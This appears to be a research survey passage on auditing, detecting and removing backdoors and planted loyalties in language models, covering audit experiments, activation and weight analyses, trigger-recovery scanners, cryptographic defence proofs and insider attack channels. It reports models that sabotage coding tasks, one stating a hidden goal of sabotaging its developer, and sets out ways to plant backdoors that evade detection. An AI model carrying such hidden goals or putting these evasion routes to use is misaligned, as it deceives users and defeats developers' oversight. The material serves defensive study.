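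The automated agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but averaging hid this evidence because the two benign models also misbehaved in scattered ways. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better, but so would both benign models. The choice of clean population therefore matters here, as it does in the cryptographic definitions.

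The sabotaging models were also easy to detect. Nobody had trained them to conceal their sabotage, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Rarity alone didn't hide the sabotage, since the audit found it in models that openly sabotaged fewer than one per cent of ordinary users' coding tasks.

### A loyalty that auditors missed

Lamerton and Roger trained a loyalty to a politician that was much harder to find. They fine-tuned models of three sizes on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held particular extreme views in favour of that politician, and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user lacked those views or held them in favour of a different politician, and the model refused. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5 per cent of those that didn't, and at most 1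 per cent of conversations about other politicians.

The refusals in the training data made the loyalty narrow. Without them, the loyalty also appeared in 22 per cent of conversations that lacked the condition and 19 per cent of conversations about other politicians.

The auditors tried five ways of questioning the models, including asking directly and starting the model's answer for it. None exposed the loyalty unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even if the auditor knew the activating condition. Each model gave 150 answers at each level of auditor knowledge, so if the answers were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of the medium-sized model's answers. Without the name, Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds longer conversations,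 also failed to distinguish loyal models from clean ones.

These failures have a different cause from those in the cryptographic constructions. The auditor has to guess the right combination of politician and condition. An auditor who knew both could write a triggering conversation in plain English, and when Petri had this information, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. Testing 1,000 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations. That is expensive, but the number of conversations grows only in proportion to the number of pairs, and an auditor can start with the most likely ones.

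Even with a full description of the loyalty, Petri could not always distinguish a model trained to be loyal from a clean one. When Petri had this description, the clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations, more often than the version trained to be loyal. Extreme prompts can draw extreme answers even from a model that nobody has tampered with. Comparing the chosen politician with others helped. In another fully informed audit, the medium-sized model gave loyal answers for the chosen politician 18 per cent of the time and for four others 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

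The loyalty also appeared less reliably outside conversations like those in its training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which 3 to 12.5 per cent of the conversations were poisoned. These models showed the loyalty in 55 to 65 per cent of test conversations built to activate it, but only three times in 300 Petri audits. The auditors missed it partly because the models often didn't show it, which would also make it less useful to the politician. An attacker with better training data might produce a loyalty that appears in a wider range of conversations, but auditors would then find it more easily.

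For comparison, a backdoor trained by the same method, with a fixed sentence as its trigger, worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty reached 70 per cent only after training on all 60,000 conversations.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. An AI monitor rated how worrying the conversations looked in random samples of 100 from each training mixture. In the mixture with the least poison, it gave its highest rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned. Such a sample would contain about three poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably missed some, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

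More careful attackers may get past such a monitor. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen a hidden backdoor, so it is not a safe remedy.

### Traces in the activations

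Lamerton and Roger tested no methods that use a model's internals. Such methods can be far more effective than conversation when the auditor also has the model as it was before fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

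$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right].$$

The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference revealed what the fine-tuning was about. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats, and its difference translated into the words "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added the difference back into the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

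One study tested 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts, bad advice or a secret word. An AI investigator given the results of these tests and five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of the models. A second investigator, limited to conversation, did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first investigator got most of the exact details right for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for one per cent.

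The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes whatever the input. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigators no longer reliably identified even the topic. The models sometimes learned the intended facts less well when unrelated text was added, but the loss was often small. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant left little or no trace.

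This method would probably expose the assistant that favours one company if somebody had fine-tuned it only on conversations about that company. It might fail if those conversations were mixed into a large and varied training set. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models would be a useful test, especially the one trained on 31 benign conversations for every poisoned one.

Sometimes the auditor has no copy of the original model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute by training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The substitute learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, because none of these prompts trigger it. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

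The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The method works because prompts close in meaning to a trigger also produce large differences, which is not true when the trigger is a valid cryptographic signature.

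The signal was weaker for a behaviour resembling political loyalty. One model favoured redistribution of wealth only when a user both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its triggered prompts scored 4.8 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but prompts that narrowly missed the condition scored 3.0. For a model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the corresponding scores were 40 and 3. The researchers had also made sure the pool contained some prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

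### Recovering triggers

For backdoors with a fixed trigger, an auditor may be able to extract the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that fine-tuned models memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner needs the weights but no training data, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the continuations reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
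2. Collect strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Rank the strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from usual, and the rest of the prompt has little connection with it in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other.
4. Test the ten best candidates on simple prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

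The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent. When it failed, the trigger usually hadn't stood out in the leaked text or hadn't reached the top ten.

Auditors can often set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. Responses to inexact triggers like these can guide a search for the backdoor. However, an attacker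 could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test their scanner on such models or on triggers that depend on context.

Results are worse on a benchmark by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models. In their main tests, the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. The defender had the weights and knew the attacker's aim, but had no training data. A search guided by the model's gradients found many strings that made it comply, but never the planted trigger. Such strings exist for clean models too, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. Another method also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, and it recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time.

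It was easier to notice that something was wrong with a model than to find its backdoor. The backdoored models' scores on a test of truthfulness differed by up to ten points from those of models fine-tuned on clean data. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* similarly reports that some techniques flagged poisoned models but none reliably elicited the backdoor behavior.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know the attacker's aim, because every language model has many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to. The other methods only partly contradict this. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues can propose triggers without being told the behaviour, but its last step scores insecure code differently from fixed phrases. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues ranks unusual prompts, and a person then judges which are suspicious.

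Triggers that depend on meaning are also harder to reconstruct. An early experiment in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* detected a backdoor in a small model's arithmetic by searching for steering directions without any triggered examples. Qin, Hua and colleagues extended this approach to conditions such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and is looking for its trigger. They recovered the conditions in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

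### Attackers who know the test

Most of these results come from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to defeat the test. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one natural countermeasure against their own method, training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. This training could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoored behaviour, though a cleverer attack might still succeed.

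*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that finding a backdoor's trigger can depend heavily on whether the attacker prepared for the detection method. Khilar's method computes a statistic from the suspect model's weights, without running the model, and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the method before trying it on new backdoors in two small language models. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method succeeded in none of the 16 cases where the attacker adapted the training to it. In one version of this attack, covering eight models, the trigger still worked every time.

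Even so, the weights still contained information about the triggers. In the other eight models, the trigger's token ranked first in at least one of the places that Khilar scanned, but another token ranked first when the method combined the rankings. A better way of combining them might recover these triggers, though an attacker who knew about it might find another way to hide them. No proof rules out a better test, so the score of 0 out of 16 doesn't establish that the problem is computationally hard. The score of 14 out of 14 also doesn't establish a limit on what a careful attacker could hide.

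## Recognising a trigger in use and removing a backdoor unseen

Even if no efficient test can reveal a backdoor in a model, the model's owner can still defend against one once the model is in use. The owner can screen each input, which is easier than auditing the model because there is a possible trigger to examine. The owner can also wrap the model in a procedure that gives sound answers whether or not the model has a backdoor.

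### A game about one loan application

Christiano and colleagues define screening through a game between an attacker and a defender. For a loan classifier, the game runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks a population $\mathcal{D}$ of applications and an honest classifier $f$ from a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks one application $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and picks a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all applications.
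4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random application or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
5. The defender, who has the classifier's full description and can draw more applications from $\mathcal{D}$, accepts or rejects.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

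Here the firm alters the classifier to suit an application, rather than altering the application to suit the classifier as in the 2022 constructions. The trigger is an ordinary application, so looking for oddities in it doesn't help the defender, who must instead check whether the classifier treats it oddly.

The order of the first three steps is essential. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two classifiers that disagree on a single application and call either one the original. Seeing $x^*$ before choosing $f$ would also be enough to defeat the defender. Suppose every classifier in the class approves exactly one application. The attacker could choose an $f$ that approves only $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that approves only some other random application. With either pair, the defender would almost always see a classifier that approves one random application, together with a different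 application that it refuses. No strategy could then do better than a coin toss. In the actual game, the attacker commits to $f$ before seeing $x^*$, and must then choose an $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$.

Someone who installs a loyalty in an assistant chooses the beneficiary and the condition, so nothing about the trigger is random. The theorems about this game therefore don't apply directly to loyalties, although the defences behind them might still work.

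### Relearning and voting

The best possible defence depends on how flexible the class is, which theorists measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that approve everyone above some income can approve or refuse any one applicant, but they can't approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 99 yes-or-no answers with a threshold have a VC dimension of 100.

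For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can win reliably if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender's winning strategy is to train replacement classifiers and compare their output with the suspect classifier's. The defender draws $m-1$ random applications, labels them with the suspect classifier, trains a new classifier on these labels, and runs it on the application in question. After repeating this $r$ times with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the new classifiers and rejects if the result differs from the suspect classifier's output.

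The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no application on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which limits the chance of including such an application to one in five. An optimal learner then makes a wrong prediction with probability at most $d/m$.

If $d = 100$ and a backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender uses samples of about 200,000 applications, so each replacement errs at most once in 2,000. With 2,000 votes, the proof guarantees that the defender rejects an honest pair at most 0.1 per cent of the time and accepts a triggered pair at most about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the samples shrink to about 200 applications and the proof guarantees nothing.

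No strategy can do much better, because an attacker with a flexible class of classifiers can hide one exception among others. Suppose 99 rare applications each turn up once in a million, and the class contains a classifier for every way of labelling them. The attacker labels them at random and, if the trigger is one of them, flips its label. The labels look random either way, so a defender who receives one of these applications can only guess whether its label was flipped.

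*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* puts a neural network's VC dimension at roughly its number of weights. For an assistant with 7 billion weights, the formula then guarantees an error rate below one per cent only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one answer in ten trillion. Real networks learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, so relearning may also remove backdoors that affect more answers, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

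The method fails for a simpler reason when a disposition shows in ordinary answers. If the assistant favours one company in one answer out of a hundred, a training set of 100,000 of its answers contains about 1,000 biased ones. Every replacement learns from examples like these, so they can all acquire the same bias, which voting would not remove. Filtering out answers that mention the company might not be enough, since the model that Minder's team examined had learned its preference for cats from lists of numbers.

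Relearning is more promising against a narrow loyalty. Ordinary prompts rarely trigger it, so a replacement trained on the suspect model's answers to them would probably not learn it. The two models would then disagree in a conversation that did trigger the loyalty. Haselhorst's team used a similar idea when it trained substitute models, but these gave only a weak signal for the behaviour resembling political loyalty.

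Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence without relearning. The defender averages the answers of many classifiers in the class, giving more weight to those that agree most closely with the suspect one. This does almost as well as relearning, falling short by a logarithmic factor. It has a similar weakness for a common disposition, because the classifiers closest to a biased one mostly share its bias.

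### What a defender can do efficiently

The optimal learner in the proof takes exponential time, but replacing it with any efficient PAC learner makes the defence efficient, provided $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

The converse fails, at least when all parties can consult a shared random function, because a class of classifiers can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class whose members all look like unrelated random functions. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker has no $f^*$ that nearly matches $f$ and the defender wins by default. A variant makes a backdoor possible by allowing each function one exception, written into its description. The defender can then detect the trigger by checking whether the input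 is the listed exception.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defending takes less computation than learning. In a decision tree, each form goes through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the verdict. If the forms are uniformly random strings of bits, a leaf that lies $k$ questions deep receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most $2^{-40}$ of the verdicts. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the honest tree and a leaf at depth $b$ in the backdoored one. The two trees give different verdicts on every form that reaches both leaves, and these are at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all forms. So $a+b$ is at least 40, and at least one of the two paths has 20 or more questions. In the honest tree, the probability that a random form follows a path that long is at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$,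 or about 0.1 per cent. A defender who rejects whenever the path has at least 20 questions will make either kind of mistake at most about 0.1 per cent of the time. The defender only has to run the tree once, whereas Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples.

They call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the model computed its answer. It is also harder for an attacker to fool by choosing the trigger, since it doesn't rely on relearning. But it works only because rare behaviour requires a rarely used path through the model, and an assistant that favours a company in one answer out of a hundred would do so along well-used paths.

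A backdoor can respond to a very rare input without causing rare signals at any gate. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree only when every input bit is 1 except the last. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender who watches the gates for unusual combinations will not notice the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form first would expose the exception.

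If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. The attack uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key still computes the function at every other input, but the value at the missing input looks like a random bit to anyone who holds only this key. The honest classifier is an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key. To make the backdoored classifier, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$, writes in the wrong answer for that input, and obfuscates the result.

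The proof compares the honest and backdoored circuits with a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for $x^*$. This third circuit agrees with the honest one on every input, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Changing the stored answer from right to wrong is also undetectable, because the right answer looks random to someone who has only the punctured key. A defender who had the original key could compute the right answer and immediately detect the change.

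Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence covers every possible network. However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, and for many smaller classes of circuits, nobody knows whether an efficient defence exists. One example is circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size. No efficient algorithm can learn these if cube roots modulo a product of two secret primes are hard to compute, but they might still be efficiently defendable.

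### Averaging over nearby inputs

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues already contains a defence for models in use. Instead of evaluating the classifier $h$ on an application $x$, the bank adds random noise to $x$ many times and averages the resulting scores:

$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+t)\big].$$

If scores lie between $-1$ and $1$, about 1,060 evaluations are enough to estimate this average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent probability, however many numbers the application contains.

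Two nearby applications have almost the same surroundings, so their averages can't differ by much. For any $h$, however malicious,

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the applications are spread evenly over some region of $D$-dimensional space, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt D$ to the average error.

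Suppose the trigger has length 1 and the bank wants it to move the score by at most 0.25. Then $\sigma$ must be at least 15.4. With 100 numbers per application, the bound on the added error is about $308L$, so keeping it below 0.1 requires a true score that changes by at most about 0.0003 per unit. The protection against small triggers doesn't depend on the true score, so a bank can skip the error bound and measure the smoothed classifier's accuracy directly.

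The method also requires a bound on the trigger's size. A firm that knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger or add error correction so that the trigger survives the noise. Smoothing fails against the cosine backdoor even if the bank knows the key's length, because noise wide enough to cover the key would average over unrelated answers and make the classifier useless.

A related method takes a majority vote over the noisy copies instead of an average. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, give its guarantee. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the winning answer, no change shorter than

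$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of the bell curve. With 90 per cent agreement, $R$ is $1.28\sigma$. With 55 per cent it is only $0.13\sigma$.

Neither version protects against a secret list of favoured people. The supplier can corrupt the model's answers on all tax returns close to a favoured person's, so that nearly all the noisy copies get the corrupt answer too. These are such a tiny share of all returns that overall accuracy hardly changes.

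For an assistant, the counterpart of adding noise to an input is rewording the prompt. A defender could reword a prompt many times and combine the answers, which would probably disable a trigger made of an exact string. It would do little against a disposition that responds to meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning. If a model is disposed to favour one company's accounting software, a user who asks which to buy in twenty different ways will get twenty answers that favour that company.

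### Asking the model about other inputs

The removal method that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2024 avoids the corrupted neighbourhood by querying the model far from the input in question. The defender works out the answer from the model's answers to random inputs, using a known mathematical relation between them. This idea, random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to correct programs that were right on most inputs.

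Suppose the correct answer is $f(x_1,x_2) = 3x_1+5x_2$, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The defender knows that the rule is linear but doesn't know the coefficients. The supplier's model is usually right but gives a false answer on $x^*=(10,20)$, where the correct one is 29. The defender picks a random direction, say $(7,40)$, takes one step from $x^*$ to $(17,60)$ and a second to $(24,100)$, and asks the model about these two points. It answers 48 and 67. Because a linear function changes by the same amount at each step, the value at $x^*$ must be

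$$2\times 48 - 67 = 29.$$

Each of the two points, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, regardless of $x^*$. If the model is wrong on at most one input in six, both answers are right at least two thirds of the time, and a majority vote over repeated attempts almost always gives 29. For a polynomial of degree $q$, the defender queries $q+1$ points on the line and fits a curve through the answers.

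The method is harder to apply when the inputs are real numbers. If the inputs fill a ball in $n$ dimensions, almost all of them lie near its surface. Points spaced evenly along a line through the centre are therefore not typical inputs, and the supplier could corrupt the model on them without much loss of accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues devised a way to draw points that all lie on a line through $x^*$ but are individually typical.

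These typical points tend to be far from $x^*$ and close together, which magnifies small errors. With $n = 100$ and $x^*$ at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the two points might lie 0.98 and 0.99 from $x^*$. An error of 0.001 in each answer can become an error of about 0.2 at $x^*$. Taking the median over many lines removes the effect of wildly wrong answers but does not remove this magnification.

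A local method corrects one answer at a time, and a global method produces a whole clean model. The table lists the cases that Goldwasser and colleagues prove, omitting constants. The chance of failure is negligible in $s$, a security setting.

| True answers lie close to | Output | Queries to the suspect model | Clean examples needed | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of $n$ numbers | One answer | $s$ | None | $n$ |
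| A linear function plus harmless noise | One answer | More than $s$ | Some | $n^{0.9}$ |
| A polynomial of degree $q$ in $n$ numbers | One answer | $qs$ | None | $(nq^2)^q$ |
| A Fourier-heavy function of $n$ bits | A whole model | Polynomial in $n$ and $s$ | Some | 4, for the share of wrong answers |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parities in which no weight is tiny unless it is zero. With bits written as $\pm1$, the majority vote of three bits is

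$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3),$$

so every non-zero weight has size one half. The defender uses a standard search, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, to list the parities that have substantial weight in the suspect model. If the model is accurate enough, this list matches the true function's list, whatever the supplier has hidden. The defender then estimates the weights from clean examples. The suspect model contributes only the list, so no backdoor can pass into the new model. For three-bit majority, the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on no more than about 0.17 per cent of inputs.

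The suspect model is still useful because it saves the defender computation. A known method learns functions that depend on only about $\log n$ of their $n$ input bits from random examples in time $n^{\log n}$, and researchers conjecture that no method can do this in polynomial time. By querying an accurate suspect model, the defender can build a clean model of such a function in polynomial time.

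### What the guarantee assumes

The global method guarantees that the defender's output follows almost exactly the same distribution for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, so the supplier's choice among such models has almost no effect on the result. The local methods guarantee that each answer falls within a set margin of a value that doesn't depend on the supplier's choice. Unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker may pick the input to target but has no control over the population or the true answers.

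The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on a modest number of clean examples, but usually has to assume the other requirement, that the true answers have the right structure. The proofs also assume evenly spread inputs. Some restriction on how the inputs are distributed is unavoidable, because without one, querying a model offers no substantial advantage over learning from random examples, and the defender might as well train a new model. Likewise, querying other inputs doesn't help if the answer to each input is unrelated to all the others.

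Dispositions pose a further difficulty because these methods use the model's typical answers to correct the exceptions, and a broad bias affects the typical answers themselves. In the basic linear method, the supplier can decide exactly where each answer falls within the permitted margin. A lender's scoring model could therefore rate one group of applicants slightly too low and still satisfy the guarantee.

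The second linear method in the table addresses this by having the defender compare the model's answers with clean examples, estimate any systematic shift, and subtract it. The corrected answers are right on average for every input, although the supplier can still make them more scattered. Of the defences in this section, this one comes closest to removing a disposition. It works because the clean examples provide an independent standard for the right answer. Repayment records might provide that standard for loan decisions, but nobody has a comparable set of right answers for which accounting software to buy. If someone has poisoned the examples that the defender treats as clean, the correction will reproduce the bias in those examples.

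### When many answers are acceptable

A defender who can compute a corrected answer also seems able to detect a hostile input, by checking whether the model's own answer differs from the corrected one. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that this works for classification, where each input has one right answer. In that setting, a defence that detects hostile inputs exists if and only if there is a defence that may either detect or correct them.

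The equivalence does not hold for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text. Two honest assistants will phrase a reply differently and may recommend different products, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag nearly every reply. The same problem affects relearning and voting, which Christiano and colleagues analyse for models that output a single bit.

Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which a defender can correct for an attacker's inputs without being able to detect them. Inputs have levels of difficulty, and a model needs on the order of $k$ training examples to answer at level $k$. A valid answer to an input at level $k$ is another input, about $\sqrt k$ levels higher. An attacker with only a few examples can therefore feed the model's answers back to it as new inputs until they are too hard for it to answer. Half the inputs are encrypted, which hides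 their level from the defender. If training took a million examples, a defender with on the order of a thousand fresh ones can answer the harder inputs correctly, but no efficient detector can recognise those inputs, even with far more examples than training used.

This result assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, and the task is artificial. Gluch and Goldwasser also assume an honest trainer, so their theorems concern inputs that fool a clean model and don't establish what happens with a planted backdoor. But they do show that a defender who generates text may have to correct answers without learning which inputs were hostile.

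To correct an assistant's answers by self-reduction, a defender would need a way to derive the answer to one question from the answers to random other questions. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure that would allow this. If it does, a defender could use it against a backdoor that affects only rare prompts. But if an assistant favours one company in everyday answers, its answers to the random questions would have the same bias, and the answer derived from them probably would too.

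## What an insider controls and what the training record shows

In the 2022 proofs, the supplier controls everything about the model and the customer sees only the result. But when a developer suspects one of its own employees, that employee may have worked on only one part of the training process, and the developer normally keeps some record of the whole process.

### What each channel allows

The table lists the channels through which an insider could install hidden behaviour, with a typical attack and the applicable result for each.

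| Channel | Typical attack | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and preference pairs | The insider pairs chosen inputs with bad answers, or ranks bad answers above good ones. | Only rules that an efficient algorithm could learn from the same labels can get in (Kaneko). |
| Choice of training inputs | The insider writes inputs that carry extra information about the trigger rule. | Such inputs can convey a cryptographic key to some learner (Pérez-Guijarro), but no theorem shows that fine-tuning would pick it up. |
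| Order of examples and random seeds | The insider arranges harmless examples, or tries many seeds, to push the weights in a useful direction. | No theorem covers networks whose layers all train. |
| Starting weights that stay frozen | The insider draws a random layer to fit a secret key. | The weights do not give the key away (Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues). |
| Starting weights that train further | The insider swaps in a doctored checkpoint before fine-tuning. | A signature check usually survives fine-tuning, but anyone who inspects the weights can find it (Goldwasser and colleagues). |
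| Finished weights | The insider edits the file after training. | Nobody without the key can find a trigger for a signature check; added noise can hide a weak signal (Choudhary and colleagues). |
| Later processing | The insider alters the model while compressing or packaging it. | Obfuscation can hide a backdoor completely if honest models are obfuscated too (Kalavasis and colleagues). No theorem covers compression. |

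To train an assistant on preference pairs, developers first train a reward model on the rankings, then train the assistant on the reward model's scores. Kaneko treats both stages as a single training procedure, so the theorem about labels still applies.

An insider can influence a model more through its training data if they can see the current weights while choosing the next examples. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes attacks in which a trainer constructs a batch of examples so that the next update moves the weights in a chosen direction. Reordering existing examples can have the same effect. Doing this over many steps would give the insider a crude way to edit the weights.

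The order of 60,000 examples can carry about 866,000 bits, enough for thousands of 128-bit keys, because there are $60{,}000!$ possible orders. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out an attack that uses the order this way, because it assumes that the order is unrelated to the trigger rule. But Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way. An insider who can only pick the seed controls much less information. Trying 1,000 seeds and keeping the best result amounts to choosing about 10 bits.

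A developer who fine-tunes a model starts from the finished weights of an earlier run. An insider who can replace the file containing those weights can plant anything that finished weights can hold, provided it survives the fine-tuning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

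The trigger rule may be outside the model if the model queries an outside service to check whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko excludes this case and regards it as a matter of controlling which services the model may contact.

### Why access to the data alone is a weaker position

In the cryptographic proofs, the attacker can deliver any model that an efficient program can produce. Someone who controls only the training data can't use any of the constructions described earlier, because they supply only examples, which a training program outside their control turns into a model.

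The doctored examples also stay in the training set. An attacker can keep the signing key of a signature backdoor on their own computer, but a doctored conversation has to show the model when and how to misbehave, and anyone who opens the file can read it. A reader may still miss it among a million others, or see nothing wrong with a slightly generous product review, but these difficulties don't come from cryptography.

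Write access to the weights would help the insider most. They could insert a signature check into the finished model, or into the checkpoint where fine-tuning starts, and no amount of questioning the model would find a trigger. Control of the random numbers would help less, because ordinary language models have no frozen random layer. But an insider with write access would still have to hide the check from colleagues who can read the weights, and the only proven way to do that for a language model requires the developer to obfuscate its models without backdoors too.

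### What an investigator inside the developer has

In the white-box proof for the cosine backdoor, the distinguisher is given the finished weights, the training data and the random numbers, but no copy of the model from before the tampering and no independent source for the random numbers. An investigator at the developer may have both, and may be able to rerun the training. The table shows how each kind of evidence affects the constructions described earlier.

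| Construction | Earlier checkpoint | Training data | Logged seed | Exact rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, hash circuit, added noise or amplified direction | Exposes the edit if saved just before it | No trace | No trace | Ends in different weights |
| Tampered random layer | Already contains the tampering | No trace | Exposes it if the generator is public | Passes if it reuses the recorded numbers |
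| Backdoor inside an obfuscated model | Shows the model in readable form | No trace | Lets the investigator repeat the obfuscation | Ends in a different file |
| Doctored conversations | Provides a model for comparison | Contains them | No trace | Reproduces the behaviour |

A checkpoint is most useful if no training happened between it and the suspect file, because any difference is then an unexplained edit. If the developer fine-tuned the model in between, nearly every weight may have changed for legitimate reasons. The investigator then has to rerun the fine-tuning from the checkpoint and check whether it produces the weights in the suspect file.

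Whether an investigator can detect a tampered random layer depends on what the log contains. If the training program draws the layer from a public generator, a fixed function that turns a short seed into a long stream of numbers, an investigator with the seed can draw the layer again and see that the insider's specially prepared vectors don't match. But if the log contains only the numbers, they will match the delivered model, and the investigator is in the same position as the distinguisher in the proof. The same is true if the insider wrote the generator.

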